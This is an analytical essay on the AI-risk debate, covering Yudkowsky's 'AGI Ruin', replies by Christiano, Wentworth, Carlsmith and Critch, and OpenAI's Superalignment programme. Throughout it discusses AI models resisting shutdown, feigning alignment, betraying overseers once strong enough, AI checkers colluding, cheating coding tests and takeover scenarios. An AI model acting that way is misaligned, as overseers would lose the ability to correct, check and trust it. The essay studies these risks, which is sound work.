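Yudkowsky illustrates this with an advance in machine learning. Each layer of a neural network passes its numbers through a simple function. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), whose slope is never more than 1/4. Training multiplies the error signal by this slope at every layer, so after ten layers the slopes alone leave less than a millionth of the signal. Researchers later switched to max(x, 0), which is simpler and has a slope of 1 for every positive x. Yudkowsky expects the builders of the first AGI to be working with the equivalent of sigmoids.

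### Points 1 to 9

Yudkowsky first argues that AI will not stop at human level. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself (point 1). He concludes that AI may improve too quickly for people to react. The example shows that such a jump can happen, but a program can play millions of games of Go on a computer, and most other subjects don't allow such easy practice.

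In point 2 he argues that a sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone even if it started with little more than an internet connection. In his example, the AI orders custom proteins from a laboratory and gets someone to mix them, which leads to microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everybody at the same moment. He offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, not as a forecast, so showing that such machines are impossible would weaken the example but not refute the point. One commenter thought the example distracted people, because an AI could do enough damage with existing weapons.

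Point 3 is that alignment has to work on the first critical try, because people can learn from weaker systems that don't kill them but not from a mistake that does. Yudkowsky says practically all of the lethality comes from this requirement. In his examples, how smart an AI must be to be lethal depends on what people have authorised it to do. An AI with permission to build the microscopic machines only has to be smart enough to build them. Without permission, it would also have to be smart enough to get onto the internet and hire help.

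Point 4 adds a time limit. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. If the most powerful developers all hold back, they only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stop completely worldwide.

The next three points are about limited AI:

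- Point 5: building a weak AI isn't enough, because somebody else will build a stronger one. A sponge is perfectly safe too, but building a sponge doesn't stop Facebook AI Research, Yudkowsky's usual example of a careless rival, from destroying the world six months later.
- Point 6: while few groups have AGI, one of them must use it for a pivotal act, the idea he had developed on Arbital.
- Point 7: no AI weak enough to be passively safe can perform such an act.

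In point 8, Yudkowsky repeats his 2021 argument that a system able to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. He infers that an AI able to solve the problems people give it will also be able to solve problems they don't want it to solve. He concludes in point 9 that even a successful project would have to run an AI that is able to kill everyone but designed not to. He compares such an AI to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless its operators actively keep it stable.

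Points 5 to 7 all depend on point 4. If every developer could be relied on to stop, it would not matter that a weak AI can't restrain anyone, and nobody would need a pivotal act. People could enjoy the benefits of weak AI and spend a century on alignment. Yudkowsky dismisses some modest uses of AI because they would require a dangerously powerful system, but he says the more common problem is that a rival could still build one afterwards.

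Point 4 is mostly a forecast about companies and governments. Mowshowitz, who agreed with most of the list, found this part the least convincing. He asked why the leading group could not have a skill or a secret insight that its rivals fail to copy for years, since people often overlook useful ideas even after hearing them explained. He also suspected that Yudkowsky was assuming someone would steal the leader's code. Yudkowsky doesn't explain how he arrived at his figure of five rivals within two years. He is also inconsistent about timing. In some points the rival destroys the world six months later, and in others a year or two years later. The difference matters because an AI that only speeds up research helps far more in two years than in six months.

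### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act is still burning all the GPUs in the world, the plan he had described to Ngo in 2021. He again says he doesn't advocate it. All the pivotal acts he knows of are politically unacceptable, so he picked one he can honestly deny wanting. He calls it "a mild overestimate" of the power a group would need to stop everyone else.

Yudkowsky uses the example to test alignment proposals. Someone who claims to have a safe design should explain how it would help align a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. He says the answer usually shows that the system either couldn't do anything that powerful or would be hard to align if it could.

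A reader of the post estimated that destroying so much computing power would disrupt the whole economy for years and cause tens of millions of deaths. The reader asked how this fitted with Yudkowsky's earlier promise to do nothing extreme unless it would really save the world. Yudkowsky answered that burning every cluster of more than four GPUs would save the world for an extended period, if whoever did it could also stop people from building new clusters and defeat the governments and companies that tried to intervene. But he didn't expect anyone to have that option.

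In this answer, Yudkowsky's task includes both destroying the chips and winning the political and military conflict that follows. That is surely beyond any passively safe AI, but it doesn't follow that every pivotal act is. On the invented scale used earlier, where the lethal level L is 50, suppose that burning all GPUs takes a capability of 75. If 75 overestimates the useful level U by 5 points, U is 70 and Yudkowsky is right. If it overestimates U by 30, U is 45 and a safe, useful AI exists. His argument depends on the overestimate being "mild", and he gives no way to check that it is.

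### No pivotal weak acts

In point 7, Yudkowsky claims that no AI's act meets three conditions at once: the AI is weak enough to be passively safe, the act prevents any other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and people cannot perform the act today without AI. If helping humanity survive means performing a pivotal act, this is the claim that U is at least L.

Yudkowsky argues that people can't stop dangerous AI projects now because those running the projects don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as their opponents. To break this deadlock, he says, a group would need an AI that can work out things its members can't. Such an AI would be too powerful for weakness alone to make it safe.

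The argument is sensible if the two sides are fighting and only better ideas can decide the outcome, but it is weaker if the projects could be persuaded or regulated. A commenter suggested that a roughly human-level AI could help the major powers coordinate an emergency response. Yudkowsky replied that he could coordinate them himself if they were willing, so a lack of intelligence wasn't the problem. Persuading unwilling governments, he argued, would take something like mind control, and an AI capable of that could kill everyone. As in his debate with Ngo, he leaves out the possibility that governments become willing because they learn something true.

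Another commenter argued that developers could increase an AI's autonomy a little at a time, using each version to supervise the next. Yudkowsky asked what they would do with these AIs before the careless rival destroyed the world. The commenter answered that they would do safety research and set up regulators and monitoring systems. None of these is a pivotal act by itself, so the disagreement was over whether many useful measures could together prevent that destruction. Christiano addressed this question in his reply to the list.

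The remaining support for point 7 is that people have looked for a pivotal weak act and not found one. Yudkowsky says there is no reason one should exist. Mowshowitz thought the failed search was weak evidence, because anyone with a workable plan to stop everyone else's AI projects would be unwise to publish it, and the people searching may share blind spots. Point 7 is the most important claim in the list for anyone who hopes to use limited AI, but Yudkowsky asserts it more than he argues for it.

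### From safe training to dangerous use

The difficulty premise has much more support. Yudkowsky begins in point 10 with how people train AI. They run a system, score its output and adjust the system to get better scores. They can't do this with outputs that kill them, so they have to train the AI while it is still passively safe and hope that what it has learned holds when it is no longer safe.

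Point 11 is that developers cannot stay safe by using the AI only in situations like those it trained on. They cannot train it through a million failed attempts at building microscopic machines, or a thousand at burning all GPUs. The AI must therefore succeed at a pivotal task it has never practised, so both its abilities and its alignment have to carry over to very unfamiliar conditions. This is one of the strongest steps in the list, provided that the AI has to perform a single enormous task. If developers extend an AI's responsibilities gradually, what it learns has to carry over only a little further at each step, although they still have to cross the lethal level at some point.

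Yudkowsky then explains why methods that worked on a weaker AI might fail on a more intelligent one. A more intelligent AI has more options and may think in new ways (point 12). Some problems may appear only at high levels of intelligence (point 13), and the most dangerous one may appear only when the AI can defeat its creators (point 14). Researchers could give a weaker AI a fake opportunity to do so and train it not to act on it, but Yudkowsky expects this training to have a shallow effect that would not last in a superintelligence. A rapid gain in ability might also cause many of these failures at about the same time (point 15).

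In point 13 he tries to estimate how many problems will appear late. His example is an AI that deliberately looks more aligned than it is. Knowing nothing else, he says, we might guess that this problem appears about midway through the sequence, so that roughly half of the problems appear after it. But Mowshowitz pointed out that humans deceive each other all the time, and so do cats and dogs. If deception appears well below the lethal level, many of the later problems may too, so we can't use his guess to estimate how many will stay hidden until the first critical try.

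Yudkowsky allows that researchers could bring out some problems early and study them. But because he thinks a single missed problem could be fatal, this would be enough only if they foresaw every problem, produced each one in a weak system, and found solutions that still worked in a strong one.

### The evolution analogy

Yudkowsky's main evidence that training doesn't settle an AI's goal is human evolution, the example MIRI also uses. Evolution selected human ancestors for one thing, inclusive genetic fitness, which is the number of copies of their genes they left, including copies in their relatives. Yet people want food, sex, friendship and many other things that used to go along with fitness. Yudkowsky concludes in point 16 that training an AI very hard on an exact score does not make it pursue that score.

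Someone watching early humans might not have noticed the difference between what people wanted and what evolution selected for, since people who pursued what they wanted usually left descendants. Yudkowsky says the difference was still not serious when farming was invented, which he places about 40,000 years into humanity's 50,000-year rise. It became serious much later, when people acquired a lot of new technology in a short time, including contraception. He expects AI to follow the same pattern, seeming aligned until its abilities take off.

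In point 21 he explains why abilities should survive this change better than goals do. Suppose, to adapt an example from *Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, that developers score a cleaning robot by how little mess its camera shows, and that the robot can't cover the camera during training. If the robot is wrong about where the table is, it will bump into the table and lose points, so training corrects the belief. But a robot whose goal is a clean room and a robot whose goal is a clean picture will get the same score in every trial, so the scores don't favour either goal. The two robots will act differently only once they can cover the camera.

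The same problem arises when the training signal comes from human judges instead of a camera. A system trained to please them learns their systematic mistakes along with their preferences (point 20), and a powerful enough system could get high scores by deceiving or replacing the judges (point 18). Yudkowsky adds that nobody knows how to make a trained system care about a particular thing in the outside world instead of the signals it receives (point 19).

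Commenters raised two good objections. One observed that any alignment method that works will exploit some difference between AI training and evolution, so nobody can use the analogy to tell which proposals will fail without examining those differences. Kraus later made this objection more specific by pointing out that developers can stop, test and change what they are training. Another commenter noted that human genes produce people who care about the outside world millions of times a day, so the problem in point 19 must have a solution. Yudkowsky answered that people do end up caring about complicated things, but that this doesn't suggest how to make an AI care about the particular things its developers choose.

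The analogy is good evidence that a system trained to score well on one measure can end up with a different goal. But it is a single case, and Yudkowsky uses it to support the much stronger claim that the goal will almost certainly differ, and by enough to be lethal. In point 22 he adds that intelligence has a simple core that training readily finds, and that alignment has no such core. That would explain why abilities generalize further than alignment, but he gives little argument for it, and Mowshowitz wasn't convinced that intelligence has a simple core.

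Yudkowsky says that nobody can yet read a network well enough to find out whether it is planning to kill its developers (point 25). If developers could, they might refuse to run a dangerous system, but they would still not know how to build a safe one before the careless rival finished its own (point 26). This argument again depends on point 4. He adds that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts produces fewer bad thoughts, but also ones that are harder to detect (point 27).

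### Corrigibility

An AI with the wrong goal would be less dangerous if it let people switch it off. In point 23, Yudkowsky says that allowing this conflicts with pursuing almost any goal, because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". MIRI had tried and failed to find a consistent formula for an agent that lets people shut it down but doesn't try to make them do it.

Suppose an AI scores 100 for bringing the coffee and 0 if somebody switches it off first. It will try to stop them. If its designers raise the score for being switched off to 120, it will try to get switched off. If they set both scores to 100, it will be indifferent between the two outcomes, but then it has no reason to keep the switch working.

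Point 24 of "AGI Ruin" distinguishes two approaches to alignment that people tend to confuse. The first is to build a sovereign, an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection and so would be safe even though nobody could stop it. Yudkowsky thinks human values are too complicated to get right on the first try. The second is to build a corrigible AI, which doesn't share all our values but accepts correction. He thinks this is somewhat less hopeless, but compares it to training a system that is good at arithmetic to believe that 222 + 222 = 555. Training might get the system to give that answer on familiar problems but fail on new ones. He thinks both approaches have fatal difficulties, which people can avoid noticing by switching between the two.

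MIRI's failure is evidence that corrigibility is hard to define for an ideal agent that maximises a score. It is weaker evidence about trained neural networks, which may not be agents of that kind. Mowshowitz offered a human counterexample: some people obey a decision to remove them, even if they argue against it, because they care more about the procedure than about keeping their position. He added that people usually stop doing this when the stakes are high enough, which is the situation that worries Yudkowsky.

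### A plan for people to check

Many people would prefer an AI that only prints a plan. A company could combine Karnofsky's tool AI with a box by keeping the AI on a computer with no network connection and using it only for plans. Suppose the company asks it how to stop every dangerous AI project. The AI prints a thousand pages, experts study them for a year, and the company acts only if they approve.

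In point 30, Yudkowsky responds to the idea of having people check an AGI's plan before using it. He argues that a pivotal plan people can't already carry out must rely on something the AI knows and they don't, so the experts checking it can't use their own knowledge to work out everything it would do. If they could, the AI would be much weaker than humans in that field. He concludes that no output of an AGI is both pivotal and safe to use after people have checked it, and calls such an output another kind of pivotal weak act that doesn't exist.

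Yudkowsky responds to boxing in point 36. If you gave someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner, they could study every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because they wouldn't know the physics. Yudkowsky thinks we understand human minds as poorly as they understood that physics, so a superintelligence could manipulate its readers in ways they wouldn't recognise even if they saw its strategy. He grants that boxing can work on relatively weak AGIs, so point 36 rules out the printed plan only if a weak AGI can't write a useful one, which is his claim in point 7.

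Some readers objected to point 30 by saying that checking a plan is often much easier than inventing one. One thought a plan for burning all GPUs might be only 10 to 100 times as complicated as anything people had done before, which would be a lot to check but not hopeless. Yudkowsky challenged those who objected to name a pivotal act that people could check.

He also worried about flaws in the checking itself. Suppose only one harmful plan in a million would get past the experts. If an AI writes a single harmful plan without knowing how they judge plans, they will almost certainly catch it. If it can predict their judgement and privately tries ten million harmful plans, it should find about ten that they would approve, so the same experts become less reliable as the AI's search gets stronger. This is a good reason to distrust checking when the AI is hostile and can model the checkers, though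 a flawless mechanical proof checker would not have this weakness.

Someone asked Yudkowsky how long he would need to check an alignment textbook written by an untrustworthy AI. He imagined that hostile copies of himself had written it. If they had spent 200 years trying to push him towards one particular wrong design, he thought he might detect the attempt, but not if they had spent 200,000 years. If any lethal mistake would satisfy them, he doubted he could reach 90% confidence in the book without spending about as much time on it as they had.

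That is a less absolute answer than point 30. It suggests that checking hostile work may take about as much effort as producing it, which would be more than people could manage against a superintelligence but perhaps not against an AI close to human level. Yudkowsky's own standard for success is also well below 90% confidence. By that standard, people need only be reasonably confident that a plan won't kill everyone, but in point 30 he requires them to foresee all its effects.

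One commenter tried to name a checkable pivotal act, in which the AI would produce design tools instead of designs. People could test each tool's predictions piece by piece and then use the tools to design the microscopic machines, which would make it harder for the AI to hide a trap in the result. Yudkowsky restated the idea and said that having to think about it for longer than five seconds was "already a huge victory", but he didn't say it would work. The commenter had already noted that the AI might claim to lack the computing power to solve the problem, and checking can't make an unwilling AI produce a good plan.

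The company could ask another AI to check the pages. Yudkowsky replies in point 35 that two sufficiently intelligent AIs might make a deal in which the checker approves a lethal design in return for a share of the universe. He says human-level AIs couldn't make such a deal because they couldn't verify each other's promises. His objection therefore applies to very advanced checkers but not to weaker ones, which would have to catch errors made by a stronger AI.

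### Which points the conclusion needs

Many of the points in the middle of the list describe separate ways in which alignment could fail, and one of them may be enough. If there were five independent problems, each with a 30% chance of ruining an attempt, the attempt would fail about 83% of the time. The problems may not be independent, since a good understanding of how goals form in a network might solve several of them at once. One reader misread the list as about 42 claims that must all be true for humanity to be doomed. That would make doom unlikely, since 42 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, would all be true only about 12% of the time.

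The argument against limited AI needs three claims to be true together. The world must be unable to stop building AGI, no passively safe AI can be enough to protect it, and alignment must fail once AI is capable enough to be lethal. If we would be saved by any one of these claims being false, someone who gives the first a probability of 80%, the second 80% if the first is true, and the third 90% if both are, should put the chance of disaster at about 58%. To reach 95%, they would have to be about 98% sure of each claim on average, given the ones before it. "AGI Ruin" mostly defends the claim about alignment, but Yudkowsky's confidence in the conclusion also requires near-certainty about the other two.

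## Christiano's reply: AI will be useful before it is lethal

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list later in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which contains 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He says he states most of the disagreements without argument, so many are short claims that still need a defence.

Christiano agrees with much of Yudkowsky's argument. He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup that leaves people little opportunity to resist. He doubts that everyone will recognise the danger in time, or respond sensibly if they do. He also accepts some of Yudkowsky's technical case, including that training an AI on a reward does not generally make it want that reward. He thinks no current plan for alignment is especially likely to work without many changes.

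Christiano therefore shares much of the worry behind the difficulty premise, but not Yudkowsky's confidence in it. They disagree most about the period before the first critical try, when Christiano expects AI to help a great deal and people to learn a lot.

### Help before danger

Christiano expected AIs to begin making small contributions to research, such as suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes, well before any AI could double the pace of AI research. By the time an AI could double that pace, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He counts faster research as help, which puts the useful level U below the lethal level L.

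Part of his reasoning is that AIs are fast and cheap to run, so they could have an enormous effect before they understood the world better than people do. He first claimed such AIs would make human alignment researchers obsolete while still being worse than humans in many ways. When a commenter questioned this, he withdrew the claim but said the AIs might still contribute a lot compared with people.

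This help would arrive too late if AIs became extremely good at improving themselves before they were much good at anything else. Christiano sees little reason to expect that order. He thinks AIs will improve AI through ordinary research, as people do. He expects them to get better at it gradually, with no threshold at which an AI becomes "smart enough to improve itself". A commenter objected that people can't enlarge their brains, whereas AI designs can change quickly. Christiano largely agreed and guessed that further improvements would take months or years, most likely years.

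Gradual progress could still be fast. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that AI will probably take years, not decades, to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition, and that it might take only months. Another commenter expected the dangerous AI to come from a different method from the one behind language models. That method might become lethal within a couple of years of attracting wide attention, or even before it did. People would then have little time to practise on weaker versions of that AI, however useful their language models were.

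Speeding up alignment research also doesn't help if AI speeds up all other AI research equally. Suppose developers would reach the lethal level in four years at today's pace. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, developers will get there in two years, and alignment researchers will do four years' work in that time, the same amount as without AI. If AI triples the speed of alignment research and only doubles the speed of the rest, alignment researchers will do six years' work. If it doubles the speed of alignment research and quadruples the speed of the rest, they will do only two years' work.

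Christiano admits that AI assistance doesn't eliminate the problem. He claims only that self-improvement won't quickly make AI lethal while alignment research stays at a human pace.

He also thinks no single act has to be pivotal. Besides doing research, aligned AIs could demonstrate the danger convincingly and use up the "free energy", the unexploited opportunities that a rogue AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. One commenter doubted that people would allow such a defence, because few governments would trust an AI to secure their nuclear weapons and few people would agree to release self-copying machines, whereas a rogue AI wouldn't need permission. That is a good objection to relying on AIs for defence, but not to using them for research or demonstrations.

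### Learning before the first critical try

Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try. He accuses Yudkowsky of conflating this with the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers can already build small models of alignment failures, for example, and no current method meets their standards for understanding networks. But nothing forces a company to pass these tests, because it can sell valuable AI without solving alignment. He concludes that having to succeed on the first critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for science.

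Yudkowsky's point 13 was that many problems would stay hidden until late. Christiano answered that people can study deception in advance, and that although they may die if they fail to solve it, solving it would let them study the problems it was hiding.

He also rejects the idea that alignment must survive one enormous leap from low to high intelligence. He says the foreseeable methods of building AI don't require such a leap, because developers can keep training a system as its abilities grow. A huge project doesn't have to be a single unfamiliar task either. AIs could learn smaller tasks that give quick feedback and combine those skills in large collaborations, which would include many people at first.

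One commenter accepted that training could be continuous but didn't think this solved the problem, because the AI could still switch suddenly from cooperation to betrayal. On the invented scale used earlier, where L is 50, a misaligned AI might cooperate at 40, 45 and 49 because it would lose a fight, then turn on people at 50 because it would win. Its developers would have trained it at every level without seeing how it behaves when it has a real chance to take over.

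This is a serious objection, because it shows that behaviour can change suddenly even if ability doesn't. But it depends on the AI already having a goal that makes betrayal worthwhile, and Christiano hopes that continuous training can shape the goal as well. He thinks natural selection is a weak analogy because nobody was steering it, and prefers to compare training to animal breeding. In his view, humans bred for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully managed the breeding, he thinks the process might not break down until far beyond current human abilities.

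A commenter added that evolution doesn't select for fitness the way a breeder selects for docility, which the breeder can see and choose directly. The breeding comparison answers Yudkowsky's use of evolution, but it is also optimistic. Unlike AI developers, breeders of friendly humans would start with creatures that are often friendly already, and would understand them better because they are human too. Christiano calls the conclusion from breeding "much more tentative".

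### Is it easier to check than to produce?

Yudkowsky argued in point 30 that people couldn't adequately check an AGI's plan for a pivotal act. Christiano called this probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He said that verifying work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development. If that is true of alignment, researchers can use ideas they could never have come up with themselves, even from AIs they don't fully trust.

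Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2024, relies on the same principle. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gives the example of a language model that writes an entire code base with subtle bugs that human reviewers would miss. A second model could point out possible bugs, which are much easier for the reviewers to check than to find.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks Christiano is badly wrong about this. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he uses his own possessions as evidence. He believes that if he researched in depth almost anything he owns, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would find flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't know to look for them when he was shopping, so the manufacturers had no reason to fix them. In the comments, he describes getting a sore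 neck at his desk and only later working out that his chair and screen were making him hold it at an awkward angle.

He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to have the same trouble. They don't understand what they want or know what to pay attention to, so the work will have important flaws that nobody notices. More effort doesn't always help. You could in principle prove that a large piece of code from a contractor does what you want, but writing down exactly what you want may take as much work as writing the code.

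Several people replied that Wentworth was attacking a stronger claim than Christiano had made. Christiano says checking is easier than producing, which can be true even if both are hard. You may overlook a flaw in a chair, but telling whether it is comfortable is still far easier than building one. One commenter said hidden flaws in a refrigerator would matter only if making a better one from scratch were easier than noticing them.

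That argument is reasonable for buying refrigerators but less reassuring about alignment, where one overlooked flaw could be fatal. Wentworth made this point when somebody accused him of moving from "some properties are hard to check" to "all the important ones are". He answered that one hard-to-check property is enough to prevent delegation if everyone dies without it. His candidates included whether an AI is strategically deceptive, whether it builds another AI, and whether its idea of "human" or "dead" matches ours in new situations.

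A more optimistic commenter argued that people can learn from the deception they catch. If a training method often produces simple forms of deception, developers can study them, change the method or stop using it until they understand more. Another commenter thought that an AI company would probably deploy such systems anyway. Both could be right, since a careful developer could learn from these cases even if a real company would ignore them.

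Checking an idea can also be harder than proposing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose but which would take years to test. Although he adds that preparation can make checking much easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition, nobody has an answer key for aligning a superintelligence.

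Mathematics has an even clearer example of work that is harder to check than to produce. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but there is no general method for determining, for every program, whether it will stop. One of Wentworth's commenters explained that people can stay within what they understand when they produce something, but may have to deal with anything when they check someone else's work. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by rejecting whatever they can't follow, as a good code reviewer asks for a simpler version. But they then lose any idea that can't be made simple, and they could still accept work that looks clear but is wrong.

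### AIs that check other AIs

If people can't do all the checking, AIs will have to do some of it. Wentworth's *Godzilla Strategies* (2022) compares this to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. He argues that such plans are brittle because people use an AI checker to find problems they can't see themselves, so they won't notice when it fails. And if people had a better way to detect misalignment in an AI's successor, they would already have used it on the AI itself.

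A commenter who worked on data storage objected that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Suppose each of three checkers misses one flawed design in ten. All three will miss only one in a thousand if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same designs. Wentworth replied that storage engineers have a mature theory of errors, which alignment researchers lack, and he expected the failures of AI checkers to be very highly correlated.

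Yudkowsky had objected to using AIs to check other AIs because sufficiently intelligent ones might make a deal with each other. Christiano answered that developers needn't depend on the checker's goals. They can train it by selecting for compelling objections to other AIs' proposals, and stop when they find a system that is good at raising them. He also expected AIs trained mainly for research to be at least as good at research as at manipulating people. A checker might still perform well throughout training and then cooperate with the AI it is checking when it matters most.

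Wentworth made an exception for AIs that work as research assistants. He said that a plan relying on them has its own problems but isn't brittle in the same way, because a person is still involved. Christiano expected this kind of help to come first.

### Superalignment

Leike turned delegation into a plan in which OpenAI would train AIs to do alignment research better than humans, use them to speed up the research, and then use the results to align stronger AIs. He called the first system good enough for this an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product", which means the simplest version of a product that works.

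OpenAI announced its Superalignment programme in July 2023, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it on a very large scale. The company gave them four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence and promised them 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

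Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic to continue similar work.

The programme lasted less than a year, too short a time to find out whether an AI could do the research or whether people could check it. But its end illustrates a weakness Christiano had acknowledged, that nothing forces a company to solve alignment before building AGI. An AI that could speed up alignment research helps only if its owners use it for that, and they will always have more profitable uses for it.

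### Which research people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a version of Leike's plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He argues that an alignment MVP should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence by themselves could also build the MVP and then have its fast expert help with the rest. Even if aligning a superintelligence is too hard for people alone, building an MVP might not be.

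Carlsmith also expects any AI able to escape human control to be capable of alignment research at the level of the best human experts. Somebody would therefore probably have an AI with this research ability for at least a while before a loss of control. This supports Christiano's ordering but leaves open how long that period would last. An AI that can do the research may still not do it well for its owners.

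Carlsmith divides research by how people check it. Some work has a simple score, such as how often a model flatters its users. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, in which experts disagree about what an experiment means but can make predictions and run another one. Research on what happens inside neural networks is usually of this second kind. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking both kinds, because people have a good record of judging science.

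But some alignment research is conceptual, such as developing an overall strategy or describing a danger that doesn't exist yet. People can judge it only by thinking and arguing, as they do in philosophy, and their record there is much weaker. Alignment researchers still disagree about which existing work is any good. A commenter on Wentworth's post had similarly noticed that many clever people can't agree on whether answers are usually easy to check.

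Carlsmith's division between experimental and conceptual work explains much of the dispute. Christiano's experience of research and development fits the experimental work, while Wentworth's worry about not knowing what to look for applies to the conceptual work. Carlsmith proposes to automate the experimental work first and use it to improve ways of checking everything else. He thinks this may be enough to reach an alignment MVP, but still expects the full path to superintelligence to need conceptual work.

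His evidence comes from comparing alignment with other fields, not from measuring how often people or AIs judge alignment research correctly. He notes that AI models already cheat on coding tasks, for instance by getting around the tests meant to check their code. Companies have a strong reason to fix this because it also hampers their other research, but they may fix it too late to help with alignment. Everything becomes harder if an AI is scheming, since it could sabotage its research or hide its abilities.

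One reply to Wentworth offered a reason to delegate even if checking is hard. Suppose developers have AIs twice as smart as people and must align AIs four times as smart. If the first AIs are aligned, people should use their help, and if they are misaligned, more research by humans alone probably won't save anyone. But this argument takes the pace of AI progress as given. If developers could still stop, misaligned assistants could do great harm by convincing them that it was safe to continue. Wentworth himself thought there was a significant chance that people could successfully delegate most alignment work, although he didn't expect it to usually go well.

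### Yudkowsky's answers

In the comments on Christiano's list, a commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, discussed the suggestion that developers could train AI to imitate human thought. Christiano gave this approach perhaps an even chance of being economically competitive by the time AI transforms the world. The commenter accepted that imitation could produce powerful systems, but said that in the limit it would produce a powerful optimiser that had worked out how to imitate people. Christiano answered that what matters is whether the misaligned optimiser appears before or after superhuman performance. He said that existing language models could plan because they imitated people who plan, and that this was some evidence that the optimiser would appear after. He asked for an argument that it would appear before.

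Yudkowsky later repeated that experiments on passively safe systems wouldn't be enough, and added that he didn't expect theory to solve alignment either. He wanted humanity to stop and make people more intelligent before continuing. In their 2025 book, he and Soares still reject asking AI to solve alignment because they consider it too dangerous.

None of this shows that AI assistants would fail to speed up research. But Leike's plan would still fail if the problem is too hard even for large numbers of top human experts, because an alignment MVP only supplies the equivalent of more such experts. Carlsmith accepts that the problem may be that hard, in which case he too would either never build superintelligence or turn to enhanced human intelligence. He prefers to try automation first because he doubts that developers would hold back for as long as enhancement might take.

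## Whether one decisive act is needed: Critch and the DeepMind survey

Like Christiano, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch doubted that safety depends on a single decisive act. In April 2022, two months before Yudkowsky published his list, Critch wrote *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, which criticised people who wanted the first group with a safe AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. He had met at least a dozen who were serious, and others who joked about melting all the chip factories without making it clear that they were joking.

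### Planning to act alone

Critch breaks the case for force into three steps. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

Critch accepts the first two steps, except that he would change "the group allows" to "the world allows" in the second. The third step then no longer follows, because someone outside the group might stop the remaining projects. A company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it reaches AGI. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

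Critch also thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. The company must hire people who are willing to sabotage or threaten its competitors. Such people will find it hard to work with other institutions, and as the company grows they may stop trusting each other. If they get a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before a rival can stop them. Employees who leave will take news of the plan with them, which will give other companies a reason to race for AGI and take more risks.

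If Critch is right, a plan meant to beat Yudkowsky's deadline could bring it closer. In the crude model used earlier, alignment research would take 20 years at today's pace. If fear of the leading company cut the time available from two years to one, AI would have to make researchers 20 times as fast instead of 10.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware by force in an emergency, such as an AGI loose on the internet, and names non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse. But he objects to AGI companies being the ones who plan to build and use them.

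Some commenters thought Critch had misread his opponents. One said that people who favour a unilateral act have considered governments but are pessimistic about convincing them. Telling a worried group that this is the United Nations' job doesn't help, the commenter argued, if the group can't make the United Nations care. Wentworth made a similar objection in the comments on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*. He said Critch had described the difficulties of acting alone but had not tried to show that they were greater than the difficulty of getting all the major governments to do something effective together. Critch replied that Wentworth was still judging the act without counting the consequences of intending it.

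Those consequences are harmful, but a group that sees no alternative might decide to accept them. Critch's first post is a good argument against making such a plan casually, but a much weaker argument that the world can manage without one.

Another commenter thought the company's attitude would hardly matter, because an aligned AGI would persuade the company to make the right choice about acting alone. This assumes that alignment has already succeeded. Critch was worried about the years before that, when rivals would be reacting to the company's intentions.

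One comment, which Critch liked, described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Somebody who could build an all-powerful aligned AI in a basement would need no political support, while somebody who ruled the world would need no AI. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and more of one makes up for less of the other. The useful level U, which is how capable an AI has to be to be useful enough, therefore falls as governments and companies become more willing to cooperate.

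### Many institutions instead of one

Critch returned to the subject on 17 June 2022 in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He quotes point 7 of Yudkowsky's list, the claim that no passively safe AI can perform a pivotal act, and says he believes it is correct. He thinks it supports his own position, because if any single actor would need a dangerously powerful AI to make the world safe, that is a reason for no single actor to try.

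Critch still thinks humanity should make a large change of course to become safer, but he objects to the word "act". He imagines an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. He would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. He expects a process to be safer because it changes the world piece by piece and alarms fewer people, but he doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

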